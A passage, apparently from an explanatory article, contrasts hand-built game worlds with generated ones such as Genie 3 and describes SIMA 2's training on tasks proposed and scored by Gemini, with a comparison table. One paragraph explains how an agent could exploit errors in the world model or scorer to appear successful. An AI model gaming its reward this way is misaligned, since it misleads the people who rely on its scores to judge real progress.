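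In a hand-built game, a designer who wants a movable ramp has to give it a shape, a mass and a rule for grabbing it. In Genie 3, the designer can ask for a ramp, but the network determines whether it slides, how heavy it seems and whether it is still there when the agent looks back. These properties come from patterns in the training data, and the prompt may not mention them.

SIMA 2, which DeepMind introduced in November 2025, is an agent that plays three-dimensional games through a keyboard and mouse. It is based on Gemini, Google's large language model, and first learned partly from human demonstrations. DeepMind then had Gemini propose tasks and score the agent's attempts, and trained the agent further on that experience. DeepMind also used this method in worlds generated by Genie 3. In that setup, neural networks produce the world, the tasks and the reward, while people choose the training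 data, the controls and the instructions to the models.

When one model generates the world and another scores the agent, the agent can exploit errors in both. It could find an action for which the world model wrongly predicts an easy success, or one that only looks successful to the scoring model. A verifier written as code can measure the distance between a lid and its container, but a generated video doesn't provide that distance, so the scoring model has to judge the image.

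| | Unity's rolling ball | RoboUniverse-10K | Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom | SIMA 2 in Genie 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | designer | coding agent, from a video | network, from recorded play | network, from a prompt |
| Motion | physics engine | physics engine, with an agent's settings | network's predictions | network's predictions |
| Reward | designer's script | agent's verifier | designer's rule, applied to predicted survival | another model's score |
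| Actions | designer | designers | designers | designers |

Designers also repair a world model differently from a physics engine. Fixing the flying can in PhysX required changing one threshold, but a world model has no line of code that makes fireballs disappear. Its designers can add recordings, retrain the network or raise the temperature, but any of these may change other predictions, so they have to test the whole world again.
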